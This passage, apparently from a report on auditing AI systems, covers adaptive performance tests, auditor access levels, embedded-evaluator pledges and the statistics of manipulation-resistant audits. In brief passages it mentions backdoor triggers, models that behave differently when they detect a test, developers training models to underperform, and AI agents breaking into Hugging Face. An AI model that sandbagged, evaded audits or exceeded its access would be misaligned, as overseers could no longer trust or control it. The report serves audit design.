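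| Floor | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Most cases per audit | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| Audits per setting | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The science questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues gave the simulated system a weakness in chemistry and left its accuracy in the other subjects at 85% or above. In the version with ready-made questions, chemistry accuracy was 25–40% in the worst setting and 60–77% in the mildest. A fourth setting had no weakness.

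The most flexible version of the test, which adjusts its bet and spreads it over different starting points, detected the weakness most often among the adaptive methods. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance did much worse and frequently passed systems that had a failing group. The fastest detections took 15 to 25 cases, but they came from an auditor who already knew where the weakness was. When there was no weakness, every method passed the system at a high rate and none falsely reported a failure. The adaptive auditors needed considerably more cases to pass it because they kept sampling from its weakest areas.

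The clinical notes are the most realistic test. A language model extracted facts in 28 categories about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, enough to clear an average floor of 83%. Agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories were below the floor. The automated auditor was not told which categories were weak, but it learned to sample them more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84). The most flexible version again detected the failure most often and needed the fewest cases of any auditor not given the weak categories in advance.

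The search was not especially hard, because 11 of the 28 categories make up almost 40% of the data. A single category makes up only 3.6% of the pairs, which is too small to count as a failing group, so the auditor had to find at least two weak ones together. On the bird images, Zhou and colleagues gave 18 black species the lowest simulated accuracy and saw similar trends. None of the experiments used human auditors or included a system that met the condition but had a weak group just below the 5% size limit, which would have been a harder check on false alarms.

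### Why a pass depends on the auditor's search

A failed audit means that the auditor has found strong evidence of a failing group. A pass does not rule out such a group, because both claims are false if one exists but the auditor never finds it. Suppose the loan model is poor at judging applicants under 25, and the auditor samples only people between 30 and 50. The evidence against the auditor's claim will reach 20, and the model will pass. This result is statistically correct, because the auditor's search was not going to find a failure.

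Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only under a strong condition. Whenever a failing group exists, the auditor's search must eventually settle on groups that score below the floor. The two claims then become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. A search that keeps some random sampling and uses every answer to guide later choices can meet this condition in theory, but the proof does not establish how many cases are enough. They recommend combining expert knowledge, which helps when cases are few, with a data-driven search that eventually covers everything. They also warn against claiming overall robustness when the auditor is weak, and repeat a concern that badly designed attempts to break a system can amount to "security theater".

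A pass is also weak because it rules out only that the system performed below the floor on every group chosen after the budget. An auditor who alternates between a group on which the system performs below the floor and one on which it performs excellently could therefore pass the system.

The phrase "every group" is also very broad, because the definition covers any set of inputs that makes up 5% of the population, whether or not anyone could describe it. For example, a system might always give the same answer to the same question and be right on 98% of questions. The 2% it gets wrong and another 3% it gets right form a group in which its accuracy is only 60%. Read literally, an 85% floor in every group would therefore rule out this system and almost any other. The system would seldom fail the test because of that group, since the auditor could hardly find it without knowing the errors in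 advance. A regulator should still name the kinds of group that count, such as age bands, regions or question types.

If the auditor has to write or generate the cases, the result applies to the invented population. A weakness found this way may affect far fewer than 5% of real users.

Auditors can measure the strength of their search by planting weaknesses. They could take a copy of the system, corrupt its answers for a group that makes up 5% of cases, and count how often the search finds the problem. A pass from an auditor who finds 95 of 100 planted weaknesses is much stronger evidence than a pass from one who finds 40. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work.

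### Objections to floors

A lower floor for small companies would be hard to justify, since an applicant whom a bad model wrongly rejects is no better off because the lender is small. The expense of proving compliance is a stronger reason to worry that floors favour large companies. The Chinese appendix calls for question banks totalling at least 3,000 questions, with monthly updates. An adaptive test can be much cheaper. Zhou and colleagues ran an audit in about 15 minutes on two processor cores, and their largest audit used 400 cases, although someone still has to pay experts to judge the answers. A regulator could also maintain one question bank for everybody, but it would have to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

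Two measures in the EU's Omnibus soften the penalties for smaller companies without lowering the accuracy a system must reach. One directs member states to consider the economic viability of small and medium-sized firms when they impose penalties, and the other lowers the maximum fines for companies that have just outgrown that category.

Performance floors can also conflict with fairness rules. Among the three invented loan models from earlier, only Cedar, with 85% accuracy, keeps the demographic parity gap under five points. If a regulator adds an accuracy floor of 86%, none of the three meets both rules, although each rule can be met on its own. A regulator that searches past data before adopting a rule should therefore test both rules together.

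A minimum performance level, or floor, for every group may be impossible to meet because some groups are harder to predict. If applicants with no credit history are hard to judge, the best possible model might predict their repayment correctly only 75% of the time. Under an 80% floor, the lender's easiest response is to stop accepting their applications. That would raise the measured performance but hurt the people the floor was supposed to protect. A rule could instead let the lender send these applications to a human, or set each group's floor relative to the best result anyone has achieved for that group.

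Every floor also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. If 10% of the key is wrong, a perfect system scores about 90%, and a floor of 95% excludes it. In the clinical notes, agreement was lowest, at 58%, on whether a patient is a high priority, a category that includes anyone facing a "major life-changing event". Two careful, competent annotators could easily disagree about that, so the model may be better than its score.

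Small adaptive tests are especially sensitive to such errors. In the example with eight wrong and eight right answers, correcting one answer from wrong to right cuts the evidence from 25.6 to 9.6, and the system no longer fails. But a second expert can recheck all 16 cases in an afternoon. The expert should recheck the right answers as well as the wrong ones, because correcting only the errors that hurt the developer would bias the result in its favour.

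Finally, when the danger comes from the system performing well, for example at designing a weapon, the regulator needs a ceiling on performance instead of a floor. It can sometimes set this ceiling as a minimum refusal rate, like the 95% in the Chinese appendix, but an average rate is badly suited to rare and severe harm. If a chatbot refuses each dangerous question with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, someone who asks 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

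Ceilings on capability are also harder to test than floors. A developer facing a floor wants its system to do as well as possible in the audit, but one facing a ceiling benefits from a low score and may train the system to underperform. A poor result therefore does not show that the system lacks the capability. A general-purpose chatbot may need both a ceiling on weapons capability and a floor on ordinary chemistry questions, so that the developer cannot meet the ceiling by blocking all of chemistry.

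## Choosing how much access to give the auditor

An auditor's access to a model limits what the audit can establish. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about weapons may be unable to give useful answers, or it may be able to but have been trained to refuse. An auditor who sees only the refusals cannot tell which is true, but one who can retrain a copy of the chatbot often can. Access also accounts for much of the computing, staff time and secrecy that the developer gives up for an audit.

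Two papers agree that the right level of access depends on what the auditor wants to show, but they seem to differ on how much is enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside the model and the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum and considers full access to the development process often unnecessary.

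### What each level of access adds

Some audits involve no access to the model. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the auditor normally works from historical data. That data shows how a tool treated past applicants but not how it would treat anyone else.

With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs. For the loan model, the auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also test cases that have not arisen yet, such as a year in which every applicant's income falls by a fifth. The test doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so the auditor can reuse it if the lender redesigns the model.

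Partial access, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. Suppose the loan model approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%. An auditor who sees only its decisions cannot tell whether a rejected applicant scored 79% or 20%. With the probabilities, the auditor can check whether about 90% of the borrowers who scored 90% repaid, and whether a slightly lower cut-off would narrow the gap between the groups.

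Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples the auditor supplies, shows what a model could do after a small change. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. If a model refuses before such training and answers afterwards, it probably had the capability all along, provided the examples didn't teach it the answers. (Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. Cen and Alur place it between black-box access and access to the weights, since a developer can offer it without revealing them.)

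White-box access lets the auditor calculate how the output responds to each input. For a model with 1,000 numerical inputs, one backward pass gives all 1,000 responses, whereas an auditor with black-box access would have to change each input slightly in turn, which takes 1,001 queries for a single case. This greatly speeds up the search for inputs that make the model fail. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal activations.

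Speed matters most for rare failures. Someone might plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot misbehave only when a certain three-word phrase appears. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, so an auditor who tries them at random will almost certainly miss the right one. According to Casper and colleagues, white-box methods are more reliable for such failures, although they may miss some too.

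A developer can permit nearly all of this without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. In their list of techniques, unrestricted access adds only copying.

Documents, data and conversations with staff help the auditor understand how the model was developed. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose feed algorithm around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's analysts found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the algorithm's objective in 2017 could have questioned the weight immediately, but someone would still have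 had to measure which posts the algorithm promoted. Documents supplement tests of the trained model but cannot replace them, because the same data and training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently.

### Where outputs are enough

An auditor with enough representative applications can measure the demographic parity gap without the source code or the weights, because the gap is calculated from the system's decisions. Cen and Alur reach a similar view of Local Law 144, which concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is right for the demographic parity gap.

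Outputs are much weaker evidence that something is absent than that it is present. A chatbot may refuse all dangerous questions because a separate filter blocks them. An auditor with only black-box access cannot test the model without the filter, but anyone who stole the weights could. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors who want an upper bound on a system's risks also test versions without safeguards.

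Outputs also reveal little about a developer's reasons. This matters when a rule concerns deliberate discrimination rather than unequal outcomes, because the auditor then needs evidence of intent, which Cen and Alur say a black-box audit cannot provide. The US removed disparate-impact liability from its credit regulation in 2026, which makes internal documents and interviews more important for auditing a lender, although a large gap in approval rates between groups is still a good reason to ask for them.

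Cen and Alur go too far when they say the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor and the public get the same model and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. They themselves list manipulation by developers as a problem for future work.

Even a perfect test shortly before release cannot prevent harm that the unreleased model has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety research organisation, has since become an embedded evaluator at OpenAI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument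 about timing is sound.

### Who loses when the evidence is thin

A developer's willingness to grant access depends partly on whether the auditor must prove a violation or the developer must prove compliance. Suppose the limit on the approval gap is ten points and a lender's model has a true gap of 12. An auditor who presumes compliance fails the model only if the measured gap, minus the margin of error, is above ten. With 3,000 applications, the margin is about 3.6 points and the model passes about four times in five. With 50,000, it almost always fails, so this lender benefits from restricting the auditor to a small sample.

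The incentive reverses if the auditor presumes non-compliance. With a small sample, Birch usually fails the audit even though it is within the ten-point limit, so its owner wants the auditor to send more applications. A lender that would rather limit the auditor's access can deploy the less accurate Cedar, so the lender decides whether secrecy is worth the loss of performance.

Cen and Alur point out that Local Law 144 calls for statistically significant audits without specifying whether the auditor should presume compliance or non-compliance. If the auditor presumes compliance, employers have reason to release as little data as possible. Brundage and colleagues would discourage this by having auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

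### The load on a running system

For a simple model, query load is a small problem. If a lender handles 2,000 applications a day, an audit of 50,000 queries equals 25 days of traffic. Sending them all at once could slow the service for real applicants, but spreading them over a year adds about 7% to the load. The lender can also run the audit overnight or on a separate copy of the model.

Copies of large models are expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Holding the weights in memory requires at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and those chips cannot serve customers during the audit. Keeping old versions on disk is much cheaper, and ten of them take up only 20 terabytes.

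A copy may also differ from the live service. Brundage and colleagues warn that behaviour depends on prompts, filters, connected tools and the rules that route requests between models, and that developers can change any of these without changing the weights. An auditor who works on a copy should therefore also send some queries to the live service and check that the answers match. This adds a little load but makes the results much more useful. Continuous logging burdens the live system more directly because the developer has to record its activity throughout the audit.

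Deeper access can reduce the number of queries, as the example with 1,000 inputs shows, but it takes more of the staff's time. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on a draft of an internal review and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier pilot, Anthropic also gave METR interviews with key employees.

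Too little time on site weakens an audit. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

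### Confidentiality as a separate cost

An audit can expose valuable secrets without putting any load on the system. An auditor can read the training code without sending a query, but the code reveals the training procedure, which Cen and Alur consider arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Getting output probabilities takes no more queries than getting ordinary answers, but the probabilities help outsiders copy a model.

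Attackers can also steal from auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and another in which they probed its public infrastructure. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. An auditor that works for several rival developers is an especially attractive target, and it might accidentally pass one client's methods to another.

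Brundage and colleagues recommend protections that other industries already use. Companies considering a merger let a small "clean team" study confidential records in an isolated environment, and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would be a conflict of interest. An AI developer can similarly have auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices. The environment should also hide the auditor's tests from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in production. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to disclose some secrets.

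Secrecy also has a downside for the public, because the information an outsider needs to judge a risk may be something a company regards as a trade secret. A source in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says this has led to disputes and redactions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and takes fewer claims on trust. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

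| Level | Duration | Main access | What can still escape detection | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, filters on or off, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems, removal of all safeguards, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
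| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models, meaning those within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

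Access labels can mean different things in different papers. Brundage and colleagues describe the queries at AAL-1 as black-box access, although they include output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would call grey-box. Readers of an audit report should therefore look for a list of what the auditor could see and do.

The levels also measure confidence in a whole company, so a low level does not make every finding weak. An auditor with black-box access can estimate a lender's approval gap very precisely, but that access would not reveal that the lender uses a second, worse model for some customers. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake portfolio blindness, and it is one reason they want auditors to examine companies and not just models.

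### Current rules and pledges

Several laws require audits but limit what companies must reveal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo annual independent audits, and requires the auditors to keep information confidential. California's privacy law requires risk assessments from some businesses but does not make them reveal trade secrets.

The EU AI Act goes further for general-purpose models. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028.

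The deepest access so far has come from voluntary pledges. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

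On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Reuters reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

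Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough. METR's team also works separately from colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The arrangement goes well beyond a typical AAL-1 audit, but AAL-3 would require white-box access to every model and the right to examine anything.

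OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can receive saved model versions, source code and training data, and speak with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls during training, testing and internal use.

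The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused.

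Critics focus on the limits to talking with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but agrees that they fall short of the pledge. The restrictions are serious for an audit of conduct inside a company, because employees can point out problems that an outsider would not think to look for, but they would matter far less for measuring how often a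 released model gives false answers.

### Matching access to the property

An auditor should start with the property being audited and ask for the least access that can establish it. The table assumes the developer does not deceive the auditor. If deception is a real possibility, the auditor needs independent evidence that the records are complete and that the audited model is the one in use.

| Property | Least access that suffices | Burden on the system |
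|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Black-box access and representative applications | Thousands of queries, which can run on a copy |
| Accuracy | Black-box access and reliable correct answers | Similar, plus the expense of obtaining the answers |
| Whether predicted chances of repayment are realistic | Output probabilities and repayment records | Few or no extra queries, but a higher risk of model theft |
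| Inability to perform a dangerous task, even without safeguards | Fine-tuning and a version without safeguards | A separate copy and the chips to run it |
| Absence of hidden backdoors | No level is certain to suffice; de facto white-box access gives the best chance | A separate copy, heavy computation and technical support |
| Whether the developer trained on certain data | Training data and records | Little or no query load, but staff time and exposure of secrets |
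| Whether the developer followed its own safety policy | Decision records and staff interviews | No query load, but considerable staff time |
| Absence of undisclosed training runs | Full records of computing use, checked continuously | Permanent logging across the company's hardware |

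## Measuring a property from the model's answers alone

An auditor with black-box access can measure a demographic parity gap with a few thousand extra queries, without changing the model. If the auditor gets the same answers as users do, the auditor needs little more than ordinary survey statistics. If the answers may differ from what users get, extra queries help much less, and the auditor needs evidence from another source.

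### How many people to query

For the loan model, a query-only audit has five steps:

1. The auditor writes down the property, the limit and the precision, for example a gap below ten points, measured to within 3 points.
2. The auditor draws applications at random from each group.
3. The auditor sends them to the model and records every decision.
4. The auditor computes each group's approval rate and subtracts one from the other.
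5. The auditor works out the margin of error and compares the result with the limit.

None of these steps requires knowing who would actually repay. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

where p is a group's approval rate and n is the number of people the auditor queries in that group. The margin is largest when both approval rates are 50%. In that case, with n people in each group, a margin of 3 points requires

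$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}134.2$$

The auditor therefore needs 2,135 people per group, or 4,270 in total. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

| Margin of error | People per group, worst case |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 769 |
| 3 points | 2,135 |
| 2 points | 4,802 |
| 1 point | 19,208 |

The worst case can greatly overstate the sample needed. If the approval rates are 95% and 90%, 587 people per group are enough for a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The required sample doesn't depend on the size of the model, and it hardly depends on the total number of applicants unless the auditor queries a large share of them.

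How the auditor draws the sample matters more. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, a purely random sample needs about 22,500 applications for a margin of 3 points, compared with 4,270 if the auditor selects applications by group. Comparing many groups also takes more data. The number of applications needed per group roughly doubles if nine comparisons must all be within 3 points at once, with 95% confidence.

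### Calibration and rare errors

Some properties, such as calibration error, are much harder to measure. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual rates of the outcomes, so the auditor needs the model's output probabilities and the correct answer for each case, called a label.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a limit on how precisely anyone can measure calibration error. With m randomly drawn labelled cases, the smallest error an auditor can resolve is roughly

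$$\delta \approx \left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here ε is the share of cases the model gets wrong, and L limits how quickly miscalibration can change with confidence. The cube root arises because the auditor has to bin cases by confidence. Narrow bins contain too few cases, while wide bins mix cases with different degrees of miscalibration. Halving δ therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a parity gap.

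Wang's best-known example concerns medical imaging under the EU AI Act. It assumes an error rate of 5%, a required precision of 0.02 and ten demographic groups, the smallest of which makes up 5% of patients. With L equal to 1, each group needs 0.05/0.02³ = 6,250 labels. An auditor sampling at random would need 125,000 patients to find 6,250 from the smallest group. Wang multiplies this by ten, the number of groups, to get 1.25 million labels, more than the roughly 707,000 labelled images that the paper counts as available.

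The last multiplication is a mistake. A random sample of 125,000 patients contains about 6,250 from the smallest group and at least as many from each of the others, so one sample is enough for all ten groups. If the auditor can recruit from each group directly, the audit needs only 62,500 labels. Both numbers are far below 707,000, so the example does not show that the audit is infeasible.

The corrected figure is still uncertain. Some of Wang's estimates of L are as high as 5, which would raise it from 125,000 to 625,000. The paper lists both 2.45 and 5.00 for the same model on the same benchmark, and the formula omits an unknown constant. The paper is a preprint by a single author without an institutional affiliation, and its reference list misstates who wrote *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. None of this refutes the cube-root law, but a regulator should not base a legal requirement on these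 numbers.

Wang sums up the result as "better models are harder to audit", which holds only if the required precision tightens as the model improves. At a fixed precision of 0.02, auditing a model that is wrong 5% of the time takes 6,250 labels per group, while auditing one that is wrong 1% of the time takes only 1,250. If the auditor instead wants to resolve a calibration error half as large as the error rate, the number rises from 3,200 for the first model to 80,000 for the second. Auditors have good reason to want the tighter precision, because a precision of 0.02 reveals little about a model that is wrong only 1% of the time.

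The limit does not apply to parity gaps or ordinary error rates. Measuring a 5% error rate to within 2 points takes only 457 labels per group. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, Wang calculates that an auditor can detect differences in accuracy of about 0.6 points, but differences in calibration only if they are at least 2.8 points.

Very rare errors are hard to find in any audit based on random cases. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000, an auditor with a few hundred labelled cases will probably see none. Even after 3,000 cases without a mistake, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

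Auditors need fewer labels if they choose which confidence levels to examine. Queries cost little, so an auditor can collect the model's probabilities for many cases and pay experts to label only the most informative ones. By Wang's formula, this approach takes 25,000 labels in the medical example, even with the mistaken factor of ten. The model's grades of its own answers can't replace expert labels. Wang proves that without labels, an estimate of calibration error can be off by at least half of the full scale in the worst case. That case allows for any possible set of correct answers, so the proof does not rule out a useful estimate from a grader that is accurate on the subject.

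### When users may get different answers

All of these calculations assume that the auditor and the users get the same answers. A developer can alter the model's answers during an audit, but a mismatch can also be innocent, for example when the audit interface runs an older version of the model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases at Meta. Researchers found inconsistencies in data Meta had shared with them, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of polarisation.

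An auditor might hope to solve this problem by choosing queries carefully. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* examines a limited version of the problem, in which the model is changed after the audit but still gives every recorded answer. The paper analyzes how widely the true parity gap could vary without contradicting those answers.

The gap can lie anywhere from −1, when the model approves only one group, to +1, when it approves only the other. Before the audit, the range of possible gaps is therefore 2. If the model can fit any data, the range after the audit is

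$$2 - (c_A + c_B)$$

where c is the share of each group that the auditor has queried. The formula holds because the answer for one applicant gives no information about anybody else, so every applicant the auditor skipped might be approved or rejected. Only the number of people queried in each group affects the result. No method of choosing queries, even one that adapts to earlier answers, can beat a random draw with the same number from each group.

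Suppose the lender has 50,000 applicants in each group. If the answers are trustworthy, querying 2,135 people per group measures the gap to within 3 percentage points. If the model may treat people the auditor didn't query differently, then after the same queries the gap could lie anywhere in a range about 1.91 wide, out of a possible 2. To narrow that range to 0.06, or 3 points either way, the auditor would have to query 48,500 people in each group, or 97% of them. If the developer can also alter the recorded answers, even querying everyone gives no guarantee about the gap.

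### Model capacity and performance

Real models cannot fit every possible dataset. How close they come depends on their capacity, which is the variety of input-output patterns a type of model can fit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* explains the effect of capacity with a model that stores a fixed number of approvals and rejects everyone else. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 300 in one group and 700 in the other. If the model can store 50 approvals, its range is at most 50/300 + 50/700, or about 0.24, before the auditor sends any queries. If it can store 700, the range is the full 2.

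The paper extends its theorem to models that can fit any audit set and still closely follow a chosen pattern on everyone else, as large models often can. The printed bound for this case is zero or negative if the auditor queries the same share of both groups, so it proves very little. However, a direct calculation for two equally large groups still supports the conclusion. If the auditor queries 10% of each group and the model can track group membership elsewhere with 5% error, the range is at least 1.62.

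The experiments used three datasets to predict whether 395 students would pass an exam, whether 6,172 criminal defendants would reoffend, and whether 22,268 people earned at least $50,000. The researchers trained linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) with 500 combinations of settings. They measured capacity by how well each type of model could fit random labels, then simulated random audits of a tenth of each dataset.

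Models with higher capacity had a wider range on all three datasets. On the student and income data, the models with the highest capacity came close to the theoretical maximum. On the defendant data, every model had low capacity and the effect was much weaker. Linear models and perceptrons had a range close to zero on the two larger datasets.

Requiring simple models, as these results might suggest regulators should, can reduce accuracy. If a linear loan model is 87% accurate and a boosted-tree model 90%, a rule that permits only linear models lowers the lender's accuracy by three percentage points, even if the lender has always answered honestly. Such a rule is as bad for performance as a strict limit on the parity gap.

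The conflict was smaller in the experiments than this example suggests. On the defendant and income data, the settings that predicted best on new cases already had low capacity and were easy to audit. The result was less clear on the small student dataset. All three datasets are simple tables, though, and the experiments did not include image or language models, where limiting capacity could reduce performance far more.

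A developer who wants an accurate model may still produce one that is hard to audit. Choosing the hardest settings to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were the decision trees and linear models on the student data.

An auditor who doesn't know which type of model the developer uses has to assume that the model can fit anything. Even knowing the type may not help much in practice. The proposed method for using this knowledge requires training many similar models, which is impractical when the models are large. Calculating the best sequence of queries is also intractable.

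### Accuracy as a check on honesty

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a remedy that lets the developer use any model. The auditor collects labelled cases and requires the answers to be accurate as well as fair. Requiring a minimum level of performance, which can also be a legal duty, helps expose altered answers, because changing an answer to narrow the parity gap often makes it wrong.

In the version that Godinot sets out, the auditor sends the cases without their labels and computes two numbers from the answers, the share that are wrong and the parity gap. The system passes only if the error is below a threshold τ and the gap is below the permitted limit. (The printed procedure subtracts the groups in a fixed order, so a model that strongly favours the other group would pass. An auditor should use the absolute value of the gap.)

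The loan model has a 13-point gap among 1,000 applications, 400 of them from group B, so hiding the whole gap requires changing at least 52 answers. If 10% of the model's answers were wrong before the change and all 52 were right, the error rate rises to 15.2%, which is above a detection threshold of 12%. If half of the 52 were already wrong, the error rate stays at 10%, below the threshold.

The check therefore depends on the correct answers also having a gap between the groups. It is weakest when they have none, which is also when the model's gap is hardest to justify. If both groups actually repay at the same rate, the approval gap consists entirely of the model's mistakes, and removing it can make the answers more accurate.

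### Why the labelled data must stay private

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows the auditor's labels and threshold can always prepare answers that look both fair and accurate enough, provided such answers exist. This assumption is hard to avoid, since otherwise no system could pass. Auditors therefore cannot rely on even a good public benchmark for this check.

The auditor has to reveal the applications to get answers, but can keep the labels secret. For loans, keeping them secret also requires choosing applicants whose repayment history the lender doesn't already have. That history is hard to obtain for people the lender rejected, unless another lender accepted them. Reusing the same cases every year also gives the developer time to find out the labels.

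Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the developer receives all the queries at once and knows they come from an auditor. Auditors often send queries one at a time through a public interface, which makes them harder to recognise. This protects the audit without changing the model.

### Setting the error threshold

The threshold τ should reflect how well anyone can do the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest using the best current model's error as a minimum, or training a set of models to see what is achievable. In their experiments, they trained several models and set τ to one minus the highest accuracy. If the best model is 90% accurate, τ is 10%.

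Such a strict threshold would fail many honest developers. The paper's claim that the check never wrongly accuses an honest developer holds only under the assumption that an honest model's error is always below τ. With 1,000 labelled cases, a measured error of 10% has a margin of about 1.9 points either way, so an honest model whose true error is exactly 10% would fail a 10% threshold about half the time.

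Fairness limits make the threshold harder to set. Among the three invented loan models, Ash is 90% accurate with a gap of 13 points, and Cedar is 85% accurate with a gap of 3. If the permitted gap is five points, an honest lender deploys Cedar. A threshold of 10%, based on the most accurate model, would flag this lender as dishonest for accepting a loss of accuracy that the rule requires.

The auditor could instead set τ just above 15%, so that Cedar passes. But a lender that still uses Ash could then hide Ash's gap. The lender can cut the measured gap from 13 points to five by changing only 32 answers out of 1,000, which raises Ash's error to at most 13.2%. The altered answers would pass and look more accurate than Cedar's. If a fairness limit reduces accuracy only slightly, the auditor can set a tighter threshold, so that a lender can alter fewer answers without failing.

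### The calculated chance of detection

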